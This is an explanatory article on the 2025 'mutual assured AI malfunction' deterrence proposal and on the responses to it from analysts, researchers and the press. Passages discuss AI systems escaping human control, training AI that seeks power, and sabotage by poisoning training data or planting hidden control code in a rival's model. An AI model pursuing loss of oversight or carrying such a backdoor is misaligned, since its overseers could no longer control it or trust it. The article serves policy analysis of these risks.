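# Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: How Security Analysts, AI Safety Researchers and Officials Responded

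## What did the 2025 proposal say?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed deterrence regime in which any state that makes a bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that prospect should persuade it not to try. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang introduced the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) as the centre of a national security strategy for AI. Nobody had built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but they were worried about how great powers would treat one another as one of them came close.

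Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They were arguing against a plan for the US government to fund a crash programme for superhuman AI, modelled on the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb. A congressional commission had proposed it in 2024, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*. They thought the planners had assumed that rivals would "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" when rivals would more likely act to stop the programme.

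The paper came out in a short version for general readers and a longer version for experts, which was revised in April. An essay for the wider public, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, appeared the same week. Hendrycks posted a summary with commentary on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers debate. On 20 March he gave an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), to the podcast of Lawfare, a publication on national security and law. He said the paper came out when it did because AI models were improving quickly at software engineering and other work that takes reasoning, and because the gap between the United States and China had narrowed so much that a plan built on a long American lead looked unreliable. He wanted officials to have "something lying around" when they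 started asking what to do.

### Deterrence and mutual assured destruction

Deterring a rival means shaping its view of the consequences and risks of acting so that it chooses not to. The threat has to be believable, which is difficult when carrying it out would also hurt the state that made it. Nuclear strategists worked on this problem throughout the Cold War. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted about four years. Once both superpowers had large arsenals, they settled into mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. This ability to retaliate, called second-strike capability, depends on weapons that an attacker cannot find or reach in time, such as missiles on submarines. It deters both sides from striking first because neither would gain by doing so.

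MAD is a condition that held without any signed agreement. It depends on both sides staying vulnerable. An effective missile shield would let its owner strike without fear of retaliation, so strategists came to regard some defences as dangerous. Much of the more unusual advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* applies this idea to AI.

### Why a bid for superintelligence would invite sabotage

The argument begins with what one state's superintelligence would mean for the states without it. The authors most fear that a state would get there through intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks used round numbers to illustrate for Frazier and colleagues how this might make progress explosive. He said OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers, and once an AI could do research at their level, a lab could run 100,000 copies of it, each working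 around the clock at 100 times human speed. The example doesn't address when that might happen or whether research would first hit other limits, such as a shortage of chips.

If the leading state keeps control of its AI system, it could use it for weapons research that undermines mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks's examples are sensors that make the oceans transparent enough to locate nuclear submarines and a missile defence good enough to blunt retaliation. The first state to develop such weapons might hold what he and his co-authors call a strategic monopoly on power. If the state loses control and the system pursues ends that nobody chose, every country is in danger, including the one that built it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes this as a dilemma in which neither outcome is safe for rival states.

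This step does not require a government to take a side in the dispute about whether humans could control a superintelligence. Officials have reason to worry if they fear either that the leading state would use superintelligence to dominate others or that it would lose control of the technology. They do have to believe that superintelligence is possible and fairly near, and in March 2025 Hendrycks did not claim that Beijing believed this. He said he was describing "where the world might be at later", after AI had become more salient and more decision makers had been persuaded.

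The proposal next argued that AI projects are exposed to spying and sabotage. Training a leading model takes enormous datacenters, which satellites can see, and a small pool of well-known researchers, so people would notice if they suddenly disappeared into a secret programme. Hendrycks called the American companies "basically an open book" to Chinese intelligence. He did not expect anyone to fix this soon, because securing the labs against a superpower would mean security clearances, secluded sites and the loss of many foreign-born staff. Rivals could also disable a project, because its machines and power supply sit in fixed places above ground. Hendrycks and colleagues considered burying the datacenters but judged it too slow and too expensive to make racing for dominance a viable strategy.

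The proposal concludes that a state racing for superintelligence gives its rivals both a motive to stop it and the means to do so. It calls any attack on a rival's AI project a maiming attack, whether by covert sabotage or by missile. Because every state in the race can foresee such attacks, none should expect to race unhindered. The TIME essay makes this argument easier for American readers to accept by imagining China in the lead. If Beijing were close to recursively improving superintelligence, Washington might reasonably threaten its datacenters with cyberattack. Xi Jinping would do the same if the roles were reversed, and so would Vladimir Putin, who has little chance of getting there first and therefore little to lose by stopping everyone else.

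Hendrycks and colleagues compare this outcome, which they call a multipolar strategy, with three alternatives. A hands-off approach would leave developers alone. A moratorium would halt dangerous development by agreement, but they think it would be unstable because either side could defect at any time. A monopoly strategy is the Manhattan Project approach. They argue that MAIM can start without a treaty, as long as states recognise the position they are already in.

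MAIM resembles MAD less closely than the acronym suggests. MAD threatens retaliation against a whole country after an attack, whereas MAIM mainly threatens a research project before it succeeds. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym largely as an allusion. He saw the common element as shared vulnerability, which also keeps the great powers from wrecking one another's power grids and financial systems.

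A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that may arise later, while a pre-emptive attack is meant to stop one that the attacker believes is imminent. Sabotage under MAIM could be either, depending on how close the target was to superintelligence. In the launch week, *Superintelligence Strategy* used the term "preventive sabotage", while its authors' article in TIME used "preemptive sabotage". Some of the paper's wording also changed between its early versions.

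### The escalation ladder and the measures meant to steady it

An escalation ladder is an ordered list of ever more severe actions, made known in advance so that each side can read each step correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues set out five rungs:

1. espionage, to learn what a rival's project is doing;
2. covert sabotage;
3. overt cyberattacks;
4. kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes on datacenters or the infrastructure that supports them;
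5. broader hostilities, which threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

The paper recommends that states build up their spying and cyber capabilities, in the hope that they will stay low on the escalation ladder. Hendrycks called kinetic strikes "pretty needless", since a government with good enough cyber capabilities could disable a datacenter without them. *Refining MAIM*, a later paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, explains the use of a ladder. Starting with milder measures gives the deterred state a chance to back down. It also suits an attacker who is unsure whether those measures will work and has to try them to find out whether harsher ones are necessary.

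Red lines determine what should trigger a response and where on this ladder it should begin. A red line is a threshold of rival behaviour that a state says or implies it will answer with force or sabotage. The proposal's main candidate is intelligence recursion, though safety researchers later disputed whether anyone could recognise the moment it began.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that states may be heading toward MAIM anyway, but that it would not be safe if left alone. A government could misread a minor intrusion as the start of a war, or a strike on a datacenter could black out a city. Most of the paper's recommendations are meant to prevent such accidents.

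The first is to make the escalation ladder common knowledge. If each side knows in advance that the other is ready to sabotage a dangerous project, and roughly by what steps, it will interpret a cyberattack on a training run mainly as a warning about that project.

The proposal also recommends building large datacenters far from population centres. The reasoning comes from "city avoidance", a nuclear-era idea of aiming weapons at military bases and away from cities. In the interview, Hendrycks was concerned that disabling a datacenter's power plant would do much more harm and provoke much more anger if the plant also supplied a city.

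*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends against hardening AI projects, meaning protecting them from sabotage through measures such as stronger cybersecurity or underground construction, to the standard that would keep out a superpower. It does recommend strong protection against terrorists, criminals and disloyal insiders, because a state cannot deter them as it can deter another great power. Hendrycks argued that near-perfect secrecy against another great power would take years to achieve, hurt American competitiveness and leave the world less stable, because a state that could neither see into a rival's project nor reach it would have to assume the worst. The point about stability applies the Cold War argument against missile shields to AI projects.

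A state that can maim a rival's AI project has leverage to ask for inspections, which would let it tell a destabilising project from a datacenter that merely runs consumer chatbots. As a precedent, Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty, under which former Cold War adversaries allowed unarmed surveillance flights over their territory. Verification, meaning inspections or technical checks that let rivals confirm what an AI project is doing, is difficult because a thorough inspector may also learn enough to steal the technology. The proposal suggested AI-assisted inspection, in which an AI system would examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied, perhaps as a single yes or no. It presented this as something for researchers to develop, and nobody could have deployed it in 2025. The proposal also included joint off-switches, which would let the parties stop a project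 without damaging it.

This kind of deterrence works only on governments with something to lose, so the paper adds two more pillars. Nonproliferation would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and rogue states. Competitiveness covers matters such as domestic chip manufacturing and military use of AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that the standoff was "not meant to persist for decades". They wanted it to lead to a slow, supervised advance towards more capable AI. In the interview, Hendrycks suggested that rivals might agree to such an advance if the benefits were clearly shared or there were some multilateral arrangement, and he placed this "much later on". The threat of sabotage would give rivals time to negotiate it.

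### A prediction and a recommendation

The proposal contains two separate claims. In December 2025 Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, pulled them apart. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, was reviewing the debate up to that point, and he thought several of the replies had confused them. (ASI, for artificial superintelligence, is his term for superintelligence.)

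Descriptive MAIM is a prediction about how states will behave. Delaney builds it from three premises, assuming for simplicity that the United States is in the lead: China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence; China will sabotage American AI development to avoid that; and the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. If all three hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence unilaterally. Normative MAIM is the view that the safest likely path is for the two countries to raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, with both still under threat of sabotage, and that people who want a good outcome should help bring this about.

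*Superintelligence Strategy* holds that MAIM is the default and also asks governments to make it more stable. A TIME article by the same writers makes both kinds of claim within two paragraphs. It expects MAIM to become the default regime, then says that the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising project would provoke retaliation. It denies that this amounts to advocating attacks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) later connects the two claims more carefully, arguing that states will feel an impulse towards sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and that the right stabilising measures could redirect that impulse into deterrence.

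It matters to distinguish these claims because the same prediction can support opposite policies. A reader who thinks China would strike, and welcomes the restraint this puts on a race, will want remote datacenters and security that a superpower could still breach. Another who expects the same strikes but wants the United States to win the race will want to harden the datacenters and promise severe retaliation. Delaney lists both sets of policies. If China turned out to have no interest in sabotaging anyone's AI project, descriptive MAIM would be false, but a supporter of normative MAIM could still try to make Beijing more worried, which Delaney also lists as an option.

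## Who supported the proposal, and why?

Varun Krovi, who runs the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, gave the paper its fullest endorsement. In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*, he called it "a call to action" and praised its recommendations as bolder, smarter and easier to put into practice than any earlier approach to AI and national security. He wanted policymakers to adopt its whole strategy of deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, so Krovi was promoting his own side's work, and his statement is not evidence that the paper had persuaded anyone else.

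Krovi's reasons were general. He said AI was quickly changing the security environment and superintelligence could alter the balance of power between nations, but he did not argue that a threat of sabotage would hold a rival back. He also presented the strategy as a way to "ensure U.S. leadership", which fits a little awkwardly with deterrence. MAIM constrains the United States as much as China, because an American lead large enough to frighten Beijing would invite a maiming attack. The two aims are compatible if leadership means making the best chips and the most useful AI products rather than having a monopoly on superintelligence. Still, an official who read only Krovi's statement could easily miss how much Washington would have to give up under the strategy.

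Krovi backed the strategy as a package, and much of it was already American policy. The United States banned exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and the CHIPS Act of the same year authorised roughly $280 billion for domestic semiconductor manufacturing and research, as the Daily Caller News Foundation noted in its article on the paper, *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. Support for the whole strategy may therefore have been mostly support for things Washington was already doing. The new part was deterrence by sabotage, which few people outside the centre endorsed without conditions.

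### Readers on LessWrong

Hendrycks announced the paper on LessWrong in a post called *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*. A moderator then put it on the site's curated list, the selection of posts that moderators recommend to the whole readership, and explained why in a comment. The moderator had "various pretty substantial critiques" but thought the paper a great effort at crossing the "inferential distance" between people who expect advanced AI to be a huge and possibly dangerous development and the US national security apparatus. (Inferential distance is forum shorthand for a gap in background assumptions, which makes an argument seem obvious to one group and baffling to another.)

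The moderator especially praised two passages. In one, Hendrycks and colleagues say that some leaders may contemplate physical attacks on datacenters if milder measures fail, but that such attacks are probably unnecessary. In the other, they say that if humanity ever attempts an intelligence recursion, it should do so in a controlled environment with extensive preparation, and never under the kind of competitive pressure that makes people accept high risks. The moderator valued their candour about things that others had "left unsaid". In the same comment, the moderator complained that the paper kept describing what Hendrycks and colleagues wanted as inevitable, which felt like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. The moderator did not say in these remarks that the deterrence regime would work.

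The praise for MAIM's candour followed an earlier controversy. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. Opponents ridiculed him, and some people in AI policy concluded that any mention of military force would damage their cause. This puzzled one commenter who worked in Washington policy circles, because American officials had already said that they might answer some cyberattacks with physical force, and a defence audience would find it odder to rule force out. Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky's position was not so different from the escalation ladder, but that he had left out the details that would convince a neutral reader he understood the size of the job, such as a sequence of steps short of bombing, a way to track chips, and some account of how countries would reach an agreement.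 If that is right, much of MAIM's contribution was to restate a threat that had sounded fanatical in terms that defence officials use every day.

Other commenters cared more about the mechanism. One thought a big selling point was that it did not require governments to believe superintelligence might escape human control. Another had for some time placed much of their remaining hope for AI governance in the possibility of a dynamic like MAD. A third thought MAIM would give a government that saw a rival getting close to superintelligence an option other than nuclear war or racing to build it too.

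These readers didn't dwell on a drawback of the low entry requirement. A government that fears only its rival's superintelligence has a reason to stop the rival, but no reason to stop itself except the prospect of sabotage, and it would go ahead if it came to think it could evade that. A government that also feared losing control would have a reason for restraint that did not depend on anyone's threats. One sceptic in the thread granted that the paper was an advance in hard-headed geopolitical thinking, but thought its premises wrong because superintelligence would end human rule whichever country built it.

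### Deterrence as an alternative to racing

In July 2025, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) made the most careful outside case for taking the sabotage threat seriously. It argues against the view that a state, usually the United States, should speed up its AI development to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The paper defines AGI as AI that is at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Supporters of racing think the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination.

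Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two states, each of which either races or holds back. The numbers below are one state's payoffs, first as a supporter of racing would see them and then as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise them. The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, and their sizes are illustrative.

| Outcome for one state | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise it |
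|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the state does better by racing whatever its rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0). The rival reasons the same way, so in this prisoner's dilemma both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. The revised column reflects the catastrophic risks of a race, including preventive war and takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals, and doubts that the first state to reach AGI could dominate the rest. Racing now gains nothing if the rival holds back, since both choices are worth 3, but it is still better if the rival races (1 against 0).

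On the revised numbers, each state can safely hold back if it can count on the other to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum value deterrence as one way to get that assurance. The other is international cooperation. They do not count MAIM as racing, even though each side is trying to slow its rival down, because both end up slowing down.

Supporters expect the proposal mainly to give researchers and governments more time to develop better safeguards, because a deterrence regime might stop AI progress at the level it had reached when the regime took hold. They think this would be especially important if there were strong evidence that an AI catastrophe was near, or that an adversary was about to gain a decisive advantage, and nobody had other ways to limit the danger. They expect the pause to be temporary, because as algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually be able to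 push past the frontier without giant datacenters that are vulnerable to attack.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main reservation is that this depends on AI projects remaining vulnerable to covert sabotage and cyberattack. A frontier project with state backing will probably have much better security than today's companies. It may also be able to use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its own software, while AI-assisted surveillance makes it harder to get a saboteur inside. If all of this happens, sabotage and cyberattack will stop working and only the threat of ballistic attack will remain, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation". They imagine a state that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system in a particular datacenter, perhaps because the rival has started to hide its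 work. To keep its threat believable, the state might fire missiles at the datacenter and risk nuclear war.

Partial hardening would be enough for this to happen, they note, if some of the worried states lacked the means for covert sabotage, or if their sabotage did too little damage to the project that frightened them. The record of cyberwar gives them some reason to doubt that cyberattacks would do enough damage, since even wars involving a leading cyber power have produced relatively few cyberattacks with a large effect.

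This is a serious problem for a proposal that asks states not to harden their projects against one another. The recommendation has to hold even when a government thinks it is close to a decisive technology and most wants to protect its work. However, AI could improve cyber offence as well as cyber defence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the balance between the two is not yet known.

They also worry about the AI systems themselves. States under a deterrence regime would want AI that strongly favours their own side, polices rivals and pushes back against them by any means short of escalation. Training AI for those qualities might make it seek power. They concede that states would train AI to serve national interests anyway, and that the extra time might help researchers learn how to control it, so they leave the net effect open.

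They also say that a deterrence regime and an AGI race both raise the risk of nuclear escalation, and that they cannot determine which raises it more. They conclude that deterrence deserves "further scrutiny" but that in most circumstances it is unclear whether states should pursue it. They are much more confident that international cooperation is an essential part of any acceptable plan for AGI. Their support for MAIM is therefore limited, since they prefer it to a race but would rather not need it.

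### Comment and coverage in the press

The proposal had little support outside AI safety circles. The closest thing to a favourable press opinion was *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, published in the Washington Examiner in March 2025 by Sébastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur. Laye agreed that a race could be dangerous, and he discussed the proposal alongside a game-theory paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who had concluded that a race to superintelligence would raise the risk of great-power conflict and of losing control of AI. He thought policymakers should take MAIM seriously and make it "a cornerstone for future international agreements". But he believed the United States could and should lead with China close behind, he had never accepted the comparison with nuclear weapons, and he ended by calling the Cold War analogy "both too antiquated and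 speculative". He supported MAIM as a starting point for negotiation, expecting advanced AI around 2028 and a need for some new international understanding afterwards.

*Lessons from the Cold War*, posted by an unnamed user on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good by careful reasoning, accepts the nuclear analogy more readily and looks for another Cold War lesson that people had overlooked. The post agrees with how Hendrycks and colleagues framed the problem, but that agreement has little bearing on whether anyone should threaten a datacenter.

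Others accepted the paper's account of the danger but not its solution. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Hendrycks on the day the paper came out and recommended the conversation to his subscribers as particularly important. But he told them in *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction* that he did not see the dynamic as a "very plausibly stabilizing force", even with the measures meant to make it more stable. He did find it plausible that a state might sabotage a rival nearing AGI, and he extended the idea to Taiwan. If the United States pulled well ahead, he wrote, disabling the chip factories there could become a Chinese goal in its own right, not just a side effect of an invasion, as it would have been before. He came away more convinced that the race was dangerous and that Washington and Beijing should start a serious dialogue about AI.

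Eighteen months later, Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece on a progressive news site, repeated the finding that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke sabotage by its rivals. It used this finding against President Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins", and relied partly on Schmidt's reputation, introducing him as anything but a technophobe. However, it concluded that governments should stop developing superintelligence now, a policy that Hendrycks and colleagues had considered and rejected as unstable.

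Most of the remaining publicity presented the idea without endorsing it. The authors wrote the TIME essay themselves, and the host of Lawfare's podcast introduced MAIM as a "provocative new concept" before questioning Hendrycks about it. The Daily Caller News Foundation referred to "defense leaders" in its headline but interviewed only Hendrycks, who was also a safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Its report suggested that the national security establishment "seems to be listening", based on Hendrycks's remark that people there had been receptive to thinking about the risks of AI that can be used for both good and harm. He did not claim that they had accepted a policy of sabotage.

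Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, a University of Pennsylvania article, presents MAIM as an example of the view that advanced AI could create an opportunity for a disarming strike. It also presents a more cautious argument by Edward Geist, who thinks AI may improve military deception and so help nuclear deterrence survive. The article shows that the proposal has entered the debate among deterrence scholars, but not that any of them favours it.

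Endorsements from former defence or intelligence officials are hard to find, as are editorials in major newspapers that back the threat of sabotage. Some officials may have agreed in private, and a former official has little to gain from publicly recommending attacks on Chinese datacenters, so their silence is weak evidence of what they believe. Still, the proposal had not become a standard reference even for writers who drew on nuclear history. In September 2026 the columnist Andreas Kluth wrote a Bloomberg Opinion piece, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, on what nuclear strategy can teach people about AI. He cited Robert Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle and the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of adversaries holding matches in a room full of gasoline, but did not mention MAIM. He hoped that the United States and China would slow down together and verify each other's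 restraint.

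## Would the threat of sabotage be strong enough to deter?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM in detail in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published by RAND on 13 March 2025. They doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter a state set on superintelligence, and feared that it would make war more likely. They also called the threat "unilateral and coercive", which is more an objection to its legitimacy than to its strength.

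The critics objected more to MAIM as a remedy than to the worry behind it. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr called MAIM "compelling" and credited it with starting "a necessary debate". He agreed that great powers facing a sudden loss of position have sometimes started preventive wars, and that governments need some strategy for the transition, though he has since proposed one built on restraint and resilience.

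### Could either side disable the other's programme?

Rehman and colleagues thought neither the United States nor China could carry out the threat. Mazarr later summarised their argument that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A nuclear threat would hardly be more believable, since the state that carried it out could expect a nuclear reply.

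Hendrycks and Khoja, replying in September 2025, thought the target was much more vulnerable. The original proposal had relied on exposed datacenters and lax security, and they added that the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Delaney also argues in MAIM's favour that computing power is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy.

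Part of the disagreement is over what an attacker has to hit. Hundreds of targets seems right for setting back a country's whole AI effort, including its chip factories, its power supply and every large datacenter, but too high for stopping one project at a dangerous moment, because the largest training runs depend on a small number of sites. Hitting those few sites is enough only while the rival can't move the work elsewhere. Delaney mentions that the rival might keep going under attack by using hardened underground datacenters or distributed training, which splits a training run among several sites. Intelligence recursion might be even harder to target, since many copies of an AI researcher working in parallel can probably be spread across ordinary datacenters more easily than a single training run.

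Attacking the fragile chip supply would also work better early than late. Blocking new chips would slow a state that was still building its datacenters, but it would have little effect on one that had already installed enough hardware to begin an intelligence recursion, the point at which Hendrycks and colleagues most want the threat to work.

A project can be sabotaged without bombing anything. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists poisoning the training data that developers collect from the internet, and interfering with a datacenter's power supply or with chip manufacturing. Delaney adds that China might insert malicious code into an American training run, giving it a hidden way to control the finished model, or might merely claim to have done so. Either could leave the United States unable to trust its own AI with military work. This is probably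 the best answer to the point about hundreds of targets, because doubts about a model would apply in every datacenter that ran it. But it works only if the developers can't find the code or disprove the claim.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open how well sabotage would work against a serious government project. The conditions it describes are narrow, because AI projects would need security strong enough to keep their technology from terrorists and other non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage them. Governments are also slow and might not develop the methods in time.

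### How long would a sabotaged project take to recover?

The delay from a successful attack depends on what it damages. If an attacker corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier saved version once they find the fault. Repairing a damaged power plant would probably take longer, and replacing destroyed chips longer still if the attacker could also delay new supplies. Even then, the researchers would keep their knowledge and might have copies of their models elsewhere.

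Delaney counts a sabotage campaign against the United States as effective if it delays American AI by at least six months. The most drastic option on his list is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages power grids and electronics across the country. He thinks a few detonations could set AI development back by years. This answers the question about recovery, but it concedes Rehman and colleagues' point about capability, which was that only nuclear weapons would be enough.

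Milder sabotage would probably have to be repeated. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks whether repeated sabotage is viable, and it may not be. After the first attack, the developers will look for the flaw that let it in, check their staff and suppliers, and perhaps move their most sensitive work. The attacker may then be unable to use its best method again.

A short delay could still be enough in some cases. A rival would attack because it fears being left far behind, so if it is only a few months behind, a six-month delay could let it catch up and remove most of its reason to strike again. Delaney similarly argues that even if the United States could protect its projects, doing so would take so much time, effort and money that China might close the gap in the meantime. Such delays help a state with a strong AI programme of its own but do little for Russia, which would have to keep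 sabotaging the leaders for as long as they were ahead.

### Striking too early

An attacker also has to decide when to strike. Rehman and colleagues thought there was no obvious threshold at which to attack, and that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, also disputes the common assumption that great powers will see one another's progress clearly enough to recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

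A state that waits until it is certain a rival is close to superintelligence may wait too long. Mazarr argues that a country that got there before being attacked could then prevent the attack, so the fastest racer could in effect cancel the other side's deterrent. But a state that fears this will want to act on weaker evidence, and may attack a project that was never close to superintelligence. Each government would know the other was making the same calculation. Rehman and colleagues expected the two to watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

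Hendrycks and Khoja replied that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They gave the same answer to Jason Ross Arnold, whose article *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argued that poor visibility and sudden jumps in AI capability could catch states off guard. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits and the Center for AI Safety funds. Hendrycks and Khoja argued that rational states without cooperative measures will escalate anyway. They added that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

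This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks governments would be calm without MAIM, since a government that suspected a secret superintelligence project would be frightened even if it had never heard of the idea. It doesn't fully answer Rehman and colleagues, who also worried about what a standing policy of sabotage would add. Once both governments have said they are ready to strike and have prepared the means, each has a new reason to read the other's precautions as the start of an attack. Whether a declared policy would calm the situation or inflame it depends on how frightened officials behave, and neither side offered much evidence on that.

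The escalation ladder is more helpful. Mazarr describes a premature attack as starting a war, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a sequence that begins with something much smaller. If the first response to a suspicious project is a cyberattack that spoils a few weeks of training, acting on bad intelligence does limited harm, and the victim has a chance to explain itself. But the attack would also do limited harm to a state that really was racing, which might accept the lost weeks and try anyway.

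### Why a believable threat might still fail

Rehman and colleagues argued that a state might race even if it was convinced that its rivals could and would sabotage it, because giving up AI development would have "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack". In both cases the state loses its programme. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis similarly argued that a maiming attack would do too little damage to deter a dedicated rival.

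The objection is that MAIM gives a racing state nothing to lose by trying. Sabotage would take away only what the state had gained by racing, like making a thief return what he stole without sending him to prison. On this view, the state may as well try, since it will sometimes get away with it.

The following numbers are purely an illustration. Suppose that succeeding in the race is worth 100 to a state and halting is worth 0. If it races, there is a 90% chance that its rivals stop it. Being stopped costs it the programme, which leaves it at 0, the same as halting, plus any extra penalty, C. C could be destroyed property, military retaliation, or anything else that happens to a state that was caught racing but not to one that held back. The expected value of racing is then

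(0.1 × 100) − (0.9 × C) = 10 − 0.9C.

The state will race unless C, the extra penalty, is more than about 11. Without that penalty, racing is worth 10 and halting is worth nothing. Even if rivals stopped 99% of attempts, racing would still be worth 1, and it would be worth more than halting as long as it had any chance of success.

Reliability does affect how large the penalty has to be. If success is still worth 100, the figures are:

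| Chance that rivals stop the project | Extra penalty above which racing no longer pays |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 75% | about 33 |
| 90% | about 11 |
| 99% | about 1 |

A state that can rebuild after sabotage moves up this table. If it can try five times, and its rivals have a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, they have only about a 59% chance of stopping all five. The penalty then has to be about 69 if we count it only when every attempt fails. So the equal-cost objection is much stronger if sabotaged projects recover quickly.

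A more valuable win also raises the penalty needed to deter. If success is worth 1,000 rather than 100, the penalty has to exceed about 111 at 90% reliability. This is awkward for Hendrycks and colleagues, whose case for MAIM begins from the claim that sole possession of superintelligence could give a state overwhelming power. The more a government believes that, the larger the penalty needed to stop it from racing. But the same belief also makes its rivals more willing to attack, which raises the chance that it will be stopped.

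C is unlikely to be exactly zero. A missile that destroys a datacenter also ends its other work, such as running commercial AI services, whereas a state that had held back would still have the building. A sabotaged state may also fall behind a rival that was previously its equal. The top rung of the escalation ladder also includes threats against things unrelated to AI, and the TIME essay says that a destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". Such a threat could easily raise C above 11.

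But Hendrycks and colleagues prefer the methods that carry the smallest penalties. Covert interference with a training run leaves the datacenter standing and may never become public. Strikes on datacenters or wider national assets would do far more damage to the racing state, but Rehman and colleagues found those threats the least credible. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and that rivals would disrupt a project because it was dangerous, not to punish anyone.

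The calculation also values halting at 0, which assumes that the rival halts too. If a state expects its rival to keep racing and dominate it, halting might be worth −20, and the penalty would then have to exceed about 33 to make racing the worse choice. A deterrence regime that binds both sides equally would help, since each state could stop without expecting to lose to the other.

### The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja

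Hendrycks and Khoja quoted the equal-cost objection and then granted, for the sake of argument, that a rival was pursuing superintelligence at all costs. They argued that threatening sabotage would still be useful, even if it did not prevent superintelligence.

They propose that the other states respond with escalating interventions, each showing that those states are unhappy with the project and willing to go further. This mostly affects whether the rival believes the threat. A state that has already lost a training run to a cyberattack has better evidence of its rivals' resolve than any speech could give it, and might raise its estimate of the chance of being stopped from, say, 50% to 90%. The penalty needed to deter it would then drop from 100 to 11. Because some penalty is still needed, this part of the reply reduces the problem Rehman and colleagues identified but doesn't eliminate it.

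The second part of Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is stronger, though they don't present it as an answer to the calculation. They want to tie the threats to especially risky ways of developing AI, above all intelligence recursion, so that the rival turns to safer methods. The equal-cost objection compares racing with giving up AI development. But if a state can keep building AI without recursion, and its rivals leave that work alone, it gains something from restraint. In the illustration, racing with no extra penalty is worth 10. If the slower path is worth 15, the state does better by taking it, even if its rivals threaten nothing beyond the loss of the dangerous project.

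The objection is strongest against a demand for a complete halt, and weakens the more a state keeps by complying. Allowing some work can deter racing only if rivals can tell permitted work from forbidden work and the racing state trusts them to leave the permitted work alone. The slower path must also be attractive enough compared with winning, which might be worth far more than 100. If winning were worth 1,000, racing at the same odds would be worth 100, and a state offered 15 would still race.

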